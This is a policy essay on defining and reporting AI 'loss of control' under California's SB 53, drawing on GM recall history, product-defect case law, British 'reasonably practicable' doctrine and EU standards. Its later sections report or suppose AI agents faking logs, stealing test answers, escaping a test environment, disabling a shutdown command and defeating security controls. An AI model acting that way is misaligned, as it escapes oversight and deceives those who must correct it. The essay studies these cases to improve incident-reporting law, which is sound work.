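In May 2014 GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline and paid $35 million, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. That came to about $16 for each of the 2,190,934 vehicles recalled. Without the cap, the legal penalty of up to $7,000 per vehicle could have reached $15.3 billion.

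### Words to avoid

NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) includes a set of GM training slides from 2008 that list "judgment words" for employees to keep out of their documents. The list includes "defect", "safety" and "serious", along with terms that are absurd in an engineering report, such as "Hindenburg" and "rolling sarcophagus". Employees were to write "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

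Some of GM's advice to staff on wording was good. A note that the wipers run for three seconds and then stop for seven minutes is more useful to a mechanic than a note that the car is scary. But the advice also discouraged "defect" and "safety", the words on which GM's duty to notify the government depended. Staff also removed the word "stall" from a dealer bulletin. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that employees worried such language might attract NHTSA's attention.

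Researchers used the word "misalignment" long before SB 53, so OpenAI's use of it for what the state calls "loss of control" is not evidence of a policy like GM's. But an official who searches a developer's records only for "loss of control" may find very little.

NHTSA's order required GM to disown the advice in its training. The company could no longer postpone a recall decision on the grounds that it had not yet found the exact cause of a defect. For a year, it had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety-related issue its investigators were considering, so that officials saw doubtful cases before GM had finished classifying them.

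The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, did not accept that GM's engineers had simply misunderstood. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* pointed out that stalling had already led to more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case over whether a loss of power on the road was a safety defect. The group also wrote to Valukas that his report omitted evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect (Center for Auto Safety, 2014).

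In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges that it had concealed the defect from regulators from about the spring of 2012. Misunderstanding therefore explains the early years better than the last two. If the group is right about the earlier case, the courts had settled decades before that a car which stalls in traffic is unsafe, and the people who first classified the fault either didn't know that rule or didn't apply it. With it, they could have recognized the fault as a safety defect without knowing anything about airbags.

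### Broken wheels and skidding cars

American law defines a vehicle defect loosely, as including any defect in performance, construction, components or materials. Judges settled most of what the word means in the 1970s, in lawsuits the government brought against General Motors.

The first important case, in 1975, concerned pickup trucks whose wheels broke, often under the weight of a camper. GM blamed owners for overloading them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, including failures from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee but not from ordinary wear with age. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) restates the rest of the test. A "significant" number is any number that is more than trivial, even if it is a small share of the total. Once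 the government proves a significant number of failures, the manufacturer has to show that there is no defect.

In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, considered Cadillacs with a steering part, the pitman arm, that could snap. GM argued that the arms usually broke at low speed, while drivers were parking. The majority thought the danger of losing steering was clear enough for the government to win without a trial, though a separate opinion favored a trial.

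This line of cases might weaken a developer's defense. OpenAI's alleged 80 losses of control during testing would be hard to dismiss as trivial, and trying to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions is surely a foreseeable kind of misuse.

The government did worse when it had no broken part to show. In the 1980s it tried to prove that the brakes of GM's X-cars locked too easily and made the cars skid. But cars also skid because the road is wet or the driver brakes too hard. In *United States v. General Motors* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted this circumstantial evidence with the broken wheels and pitman arms of the earlier cases, and ruled for GM. Most misbehaviour by AI models is similarly hard to trace to a defect, because a developer can blame an odd instruction, a badly built test or, as Anthropic did in July 2026, an internet connection that someone had left open.

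### So far as is reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that sounds even looser. Employers owe the public a similar duty.

The courts had worked out what the phrase meant 25 years earlier, in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Coal Board said that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith explained that an employer must weigh the risk, before any accident, against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board lost because it had relied on the cost of securing all its roadways and had not shown that securing this one was out of proportion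 to the danger.

The 1974 act also puts the burden of proof on the employer, who must show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. An employer that never assessed a risk will find that difficult. This removes much of the benefit of staying ignorant, although the phrase "reasonably practicable" remains vague.

The duty doesn't depend on injury either. Inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in a cooling tower at London's Science Museum. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction for exposing the public to a risk, without requiring proof that a passer-by had breathed in the bacteria.

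The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), later published figures to guide these judgments, most fully in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| A worker's chance of being killed exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year | Intolerable |
| A member of the public's chance of being killed by someone else's activity exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year | Intolerable |
| An accident that kills 50 or more people has a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year | Intolerable |
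| An individual's chance of being killed is below 1 in a million a year | Broadly acceptable |

Between the limits, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The figures are guidance, so a court need not follow them.

The third row happens to use almost the same number of deaths as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which gives no figure for likelihood. HSE's guideline shows that a regulator can set one. Under the guideline, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing 50 people would not be intolerable, but the company responsible would still have to look for ways to lower it.

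Suppose a disaster would kill 50 people, and a safeguard would cut its chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year for 20 years. The safeguard would prevent 0.09 deaths on average (50 × 0.00009 × 20). If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, that benefit is worth £180,000, and if "gross disproportion" means ten times the benefit, the company should spend up to £1.8 million on the safeguard. But if the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 a year and the safeguard still cuts it by nine-tenths, the company should spend up to £180 million. Engineers can estimate how often a chemical tank will leak from long records of valves and welds, but two competent AI researchers could easily differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of the chance that a model will escape human control. They would then calculate very different spending limits.

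The European Commission thought the British phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" was too lenient on employers. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work" and allowed exceptions only for unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission argued that British employers could escape liability because a precaution cost too much. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05), decided in 2007, the Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that British law fell short. The phrase survived largely because British courts had a long record of judgments applying it, which the Commission could have searched for a lenient result.

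### Broad requirements and technical standards

The EU usually relies instead on technical standards to spell out what open-ended safety terms require. Until the 1980s, its legislators tried to write products' technical details into the law, and agreement on a single type of product could take years. Under the "New Approach" of 1985, they write only broad essential requirements. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, then draft the technical standards at the Commission's request.

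If the Commission accepts a technical standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, the standard becomes "harmonised". Authorities must then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer can ignore the standard, but must then show another way that its product complies.

Machinery law contains an example close to loss of control. The legislature set an essential requirement that most machines have an emergency stop that can avert danger. Engineers then wrote a technical standard, EN ISO 13850, with specific requirements an inspector can check. The stop must override the machine's other functions, the button must be red, and resetting it must not by itself restart the machine.

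The method has weaknesses. Companies can afford to send experts to years of committee meetings, but consumer groups and trade unions mostly can't. For decades the public also had to buy many of the resulting standards. The Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that there was an overriding public interest in releasing four toy-safety standards, because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

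The presumption also has limits. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had used crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and minerals in the stone swelled and damaged the building. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone, but that the presumption did not determine whether the stone was fit for sale under Irish contract law. Since then, the Commission has checked draft standards more strictly before accepting them, which has further delayed an already slow process.

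The AI Act follows the same model. It requires, for example, that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, with a "stop" button or something similar. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for technical standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, dealt with quality management, and the two bodies hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing.

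Even a complete set of the requested standards would not define loss of control for frontier models, because the 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models. The AI Act allows harmonised standards for those models too, but the people drafting them would first have to know what to require. The engineers who specified a red stop button for machinery recorded what factories had already learned, whereas no AI developer has an established way to demonstrate that a model will reliably stop when told to.

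### What gave these terms their meaning

"Defect" and "reasonably practicable" are hardly more precise than "loss of control", but lawyers can now give fairly confident advice about both because courts have applied them to decades of accidents. Broken wheels and collapsing mine roofs were common enough for judges to compare cases, and the injured or their families had a reason to sue. Frontier developers have had few public incidents and, so far, no known injury that SB 53's clause on loss of control would cover. Their private records may contain many more incidents, but courts can't use incidents they never see to clarify the term.

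Outsiders could also examine the evidence in product cases. Anyone could buy a used Cobalt and take apart its ignition switch, and the expert who did so found what GM's own investigators had missed. People outside OpenAI can't buy its unreleased models to examine them in this way.

Evidence about AI could be better because developers can repeat a test on an exact copy of a model. This would have helped the government in the X-car case, where it could not recreate the skids that drivers described. But to repeat a test, the developer has to preserve the model, its instructions and the environment in which it acted, and OpenAI's agents had faked some of the logs that would record them.

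Products also stay the same for longer than AI models do. Many 2005 Cobalts were still on the road when the car's switch came before the courts ten years later. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so a ruling on whether its operators had lost control of it could come long after anyone had stopped using it. The ruling would matter to later models only if the court explained it in terms that apply beyond a particular design, as Asquith did when he told mine owners to weigh the risk against the sacrifice.

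## Ways to draft a loss-of-control duty

To improve on SB 53's reporting duty, a legislature could first delete the injury requirement, which kept the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 outside the act's loss-of-control clause. It would then have to decide whether to leave "loss of control" undefined, define it in general words, replace it with a list of measurable events, or combine a general definition with examples and a rule for doubtful cases.

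### Four clauses

The clauses below are illustrative and are not taken from any statute or bill. None requires an injury, so differences in their results come from how they describe the event.

> *Illustrative clause 1 leaves "loss of control" undefined.* A frontier developer shall report any loss of control of a frontier model within 15 days of discovering it.

> *Illustrative clause 2, a general definition.* The same duty applies, and "loss of control" means humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model.

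> *Illustrative clause 3, a closed list.* A frontier developer shall report within 15 days if a frontier model (a) connects to a computer or network that its operators had not authorised it to use, (b) continues to act for more than 60 seconds after a stop command, or (c) uses login details that no authorised person gave it. The developer need not report any other event.

> *Illustrative clause 4 combines a definition with examples, a safe harbour and a rule for doubtful cases.* "Loss of control" means that a frontier model, or a system containing one, acts outside the limits its operators set and they do not prevent or promptly stop it. Examples are the events listed in clause 3 and any injury that the operators could have prevented by stopping the model. Behaviour that a developer planned in writing to elicit in a test does not count if it stays inside the test. A developer that reasonably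 doubts whether an event qualifies shall report the facts within 15 days and need not concede that it does. The state may not penalise a developer for misclassifying an event if the developer reported the facts in good faith.

The second clause uses the Code's definition. The fourth borrows its rule on doubtful cases from American product-safety law.

The fourth clause also covers "a system containing" a model, because an AI agent is a model plus the software that lets it act. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 policy documents and found the boundary between models and systems poorly defined. If an agent's surrounding software ignores a stop command, a developer could argue under SB 53 that nobody lost control of the model itself.

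### The same four cases

Diver's method of testing a legal text needs the answers that the rulemaker intended. Suppose the legislature wants to hear about models that break out of their limits and models that hurt people, but does not want a report on every software error or every successful test. It might then give these answers to four cases:

- During a hacking test, a model finds a way onto the internet and reads a few public web pages before staff shut it down. Nobody is harmed, but the legislature wants a report.
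- A customer tells an agent to delete duplicate records. The agent misreads the instruction and deletes them all. The legislature does not want a report.
- Testers tell a model that they are about to shut it down, to see what it will do. It disables the shutdown command and keeps working for ten minutes, although the testers could have cut the power at any time. The legislature does not want a separate report.
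- A model controlling a warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm. The supervisor had a working stop button but was looking at another screen. The legislature wants a report.

In the table, a false alarm is a report the legislature did not want, and a miss is a report it wanted that was not made.

| Case | Undefined term | General definition | Closed list | Definition, examples and doubt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
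| Model leaves its test environment and harms no one | Unclear | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |
| Agent deletes data after misreading an instruction | Unclear | Unclear | Correct | False alarm, probably a short report of a doubtful case |
| Model resists shutdown in a staged evaluation | Unclear | Unclear | False alarm | Correct |
| Injury by a model its operator could have stopped | Unclear | Miss | Miss | Correct |

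Under the undefined term, it is unclear whether the developer must report any of the cases. The developer decides first, so it can choose not to report whenever there is doubt. That would happen to be right for the deleted records and the staged evaluation, but the state would never learn about the escape or the broken arm.

The Code's definition handles the escape better, because staff who cannot keep a model where they told it to stay cannot reliably direct it. The word "reliably" helps less with the deleted records, since one misread instruction may or may not show that people cannot rely on the agent. The definition does worse on the warehouse case, which goes from arguably covered to clearly not covered, because the supervisor could still stop the robot and failed to do so.

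The closed list gives a clear result in every case, and an inspector could check most of it against computer logs, but some of the results are wrong. The shutdown test triggers a report because the list has no exception for tests, while the warehouse accident does not trigger one because nobody sent a stop command. A list written in 2025 would probably also have omitted hundreds of agents coordinating through a shared message board.

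Developers could also design around the list. Installing software that cuts a model's power 55 seconds after any stop command would be a welcome response, but telling staff to investigate before they send a formal stop command would be dangerous.

The fourth clause does best, partly because its examples fit these cases well. In an unforeseen case, only its general words and the rule on doubtful cases would help. The rule gives the state the facts while the term's meaning is still in dispute, though it doesn't settle that meaning.

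That rule works only if someone at the company feels doubt. GM's engineers do not seem to have doubted that a stalling car was a matter of customer convenience. The listed examples are meant to catch such confident mistakes, so the clause needs both parts. The clause's exception for tests also needs a safeguard, since a developer could write a test plan broad enough to cover almost any behaviour. Requiring the developer to date and save each plan before the test begins would help.

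The scores depend on which answers the legislature wanted. If it regarded the broken arm as an ordinary workplace accident, for example, the second and third clauses would be correct and the fourth would raise a false alarm.

Sun and colleagues distinguish conceptual definitions, which explain what something is, from operational ones, which let people apply the term. They propose one of each for "AI model" and "AI system". The Code's definition of loss of control is conceptual and the closed list is operational, so their approach favours something like the fourth clause. They also traced most official definitions of AI terms to a few sources and found that copying had spread the sources' ambiguities. The same has begun to happen with loss of control, since OpenAI and METR both took their definitions from the Code.

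### What OpenAI asked for

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI described as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

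OpenAI's wording avoids the term "loss of control" and is closest to the closed list. It would cover the Hugging Face attack, in which models stole test answers, and its use of "could" seems to extend it to failed attempts. However, OpenAI's wording would cover none of the four cases in the table. The model that escaped its test got past only its developer's controls, and the other cases do not involve a third party's security or secrets.

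The word "and" narrows the proposal further. A model that broke into a hospital's computers and shut them down without reading any records would bypass the hospital's security but might not compromise confidential information. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover that case. A developer's lawyer might object that "or" also covers harmless attempts, which is fair if the state wants only a few serious reports.

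Nathan Calvin of Encode had some criticisms but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and three months later the governor was still recommending expanded incident reporting.

### Senator Wiener and the governor

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack in several possible ways. One was its duty to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including those in which a model acted without a user's request. The duty did not require an injury. Its application to the harmless escape would still have been arguable, because a developer could deny that a model reading public web pages had demonstrably increased any such risk.

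New York's 2025 bill offered legislators another alternative when they passed SB 53. California required developers to report hacking only if it caused physical harm, while New York's bill also covered potential serious harm (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). New York later adopted California's narrower list.

Governor Newsom addressed the subject again after the summer's incidents, signing *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on September 18. The order describes AI agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security protocols. It directs state agencies to develop recommendations on expanded incident reporting, emergency shutdowns, mandatory independent verification and auditors embedded in AI companies (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

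The November 18 recommendations include expanded reporting and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators support an urgency clause. A new definition passed in spring 2027 might therefore not apply until 2028.

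### Cost and over-reporting

The main objection to OpenAI's request is the cost of monitoring. OpenAI said that its new safeguards for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that similar requirements could create a "moat" protecting large developers from smaller rivals, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made the same argument about smaller companies a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements.

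Monitoring a model costs far more than reporting what the monitoring finds. A legislature could spare small developers that expense by requiring them to report only what they happen to discover, but they would then have a reason not to look. It could instead require monitoring in proportion to a model's abilities, although that would add another undefined term to the law.

The fourth clause would also produce more reports than SB 53 does. If ten developers each have five hard-to-classify malfunctions a year, the state would receive 50 reports about them, or about one a week. At two hours each, reading them would take 100 hours. If widely used agents produced a hundred times as many such cases, the 5,000 reports would take 10,000 hours, which is a year's work for five or six people. California could afford the staff, but an official reading thousands of reports about deleted records could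 easily miss the one about an escape. The state could reduce the burden by letting developers group similar minor events into a monthly list.

Officials would also need a way to sort the incident reports they receive. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), treats this triage and the level of detail in developers' frameworks as two of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The two choices are connected because officials can compare an incident report with a framework that describes the developer's limits and stop procedures in detail, but have no basis for comparison if the framework says only that the company maintains appropriate control.

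Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's basic approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices and has the government verify their claims. They also want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote their report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes a more formal method of triage, in which officials would apply eight criteria in sequence. It argues that officials must escalate a case early enough for other countries to help contain it. Requiring that someone has already died or been injured fits badly with that aim.

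Even a well-worded duty can miss incidents if it falls on the wrong people. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue for independent reporting that also covers open models and the agents built on them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. The four illustrative clauses apply only to frontier developers, so they would miss such a worm unless it used a frontier model.

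### What to put in the statute

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares definitions in statutes with those in agency regulations. Agencies can usually write more detailed definitions and update them faster, and they often have more technical expertise. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. A legislature can get some of the advantages of each by enacting a broad definition and authorising an agency to add a more specific one.

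The paper gives two examples of this approach. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI described powerful models in general terms, told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions, and provided an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have given its agency much less freedom. From 2027 the agency could have changed the computing-power thresholds but not the rest of the definition, and if it had failed to act, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

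The executive order's structure suits loss of control better, because new technology may produce new kinds of event as well as new numbers. The statute could contain the general definition, the duty to report doubtful cases, the safe harbour and the penalties, and leave the examples, the 60-second limit and the form of the report to regulations. It would also need a starting list of examples in case the agency was late, as the European bodies writing technical standards for the AI Act have been.

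A regulation generally cannot override a statute, so an agency can add events only if the legislature expressly allows it. If the legislature enacted the third clause as written, an agency could not add a fourth event, even if one were clearly needed. California would have to amend SB 53 to add one, whereas New York's new office could probably add examples by regulation from January 2027.

The Institute for Law & AI also warns against definitions built on layers of indirect measures. For instance, computing power is a rough measure of a model's abilities, which are a rough measure of its danger. The 60-second limit has the same problem, since a slow shutdown is only a rough sign that people have lost control, and many are harmless. That is a reason to set the limit in a regulation that an agency can revise every year.

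A safe harbour belongs in the statute because it limits what the state can punish, and legislators should keep it narrow. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that compliance with a federal AI law should not protect a company from liability under state law. The fourth clause is compatible with that position because it protects a developer that reports the facts of an event but misclassifies it from state punishment, and a person injured by the model could still sue.

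### What became of SB 813

California passed two laws on outside auditors in 2026, and one of them nearly created a body that could have made terms like "loss of control" easier to apply. As it stood in July, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have established a state commission to write criteria for auditors. The criteria would have included a "minimum compliance standard" for judging whether an AI system met the requirements of state law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). To write such a standard for SB 53, the commission would probably have had to say what a loss of control looks like in practice.

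Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and its power to write these criteria. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill as premature. The Senate approved the amended bill 37–0, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

The final act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations." An auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the fact that it had an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

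The act never explains how a standard becomes "identified", as the Business Software Alliance objected. The group also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy voluntary audits to protect themselves against lawsuits. That pressure might be useful if the audits were good, but a company could hardly know in advance which audits a court would take seriously.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, CIO Dive reports. Auditors must register starting in 2029, according to Moses, but this law does not require developers to have an audit either.

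### What an auditor can check

An auditor can establish facts without settling what "loss of control" means. Suppose a developer uses the term only for models running on computers the developer cannot reach. An auditor reads 200 malfunction records and finds none that fit this definition, but in 12 of them a model on the developer's own servers ignored a stop command. The developer passes if the auditor only has to check whether it followed its own definition. If the auditor must also describe borderline events to the state, officials learn about all 12 and can decide for themselves whether to call them loss of control.

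The auditor cannot decide whether the company's definition is legally correct. Auditors might disagree about it, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor could hire one who accepts it. Illinois will face this problem when its mandatory audits begin in 2028.

Vague promises are also hard to audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies and concluded that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that third-party audits depend on prerequisites that OpenAI's federal proposal did not spell out. An auditor can confirm that a model stopped within 60 seconds in 990 of 1,000 trials, but someone else has to decide whether 99% counts as reliable.

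Anthropic has proposed a stronger role for outsiders. Under its plan, as described in the Assembly committee's analysis, independent evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report. They would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the report's main claims. Two evaluators might still understand loss of control differently, but the public could see the disagreement. ARI would have the government do this work at first, because no established private market for it exists yet.

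Any auditor also needs surviving evidence and permission to examine it. State laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep, as LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. A duty to preserve logs, instructions and the model version involved would be useful under any of the four clauses and would not require anyone to classify the event first.

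What outside investigators could learn about the Hugging Face attack depended on what OpenAI let them examine. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to activity from an 18-day period beginning on June 26, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. They could establish much of what the agents did during those 18 days, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.
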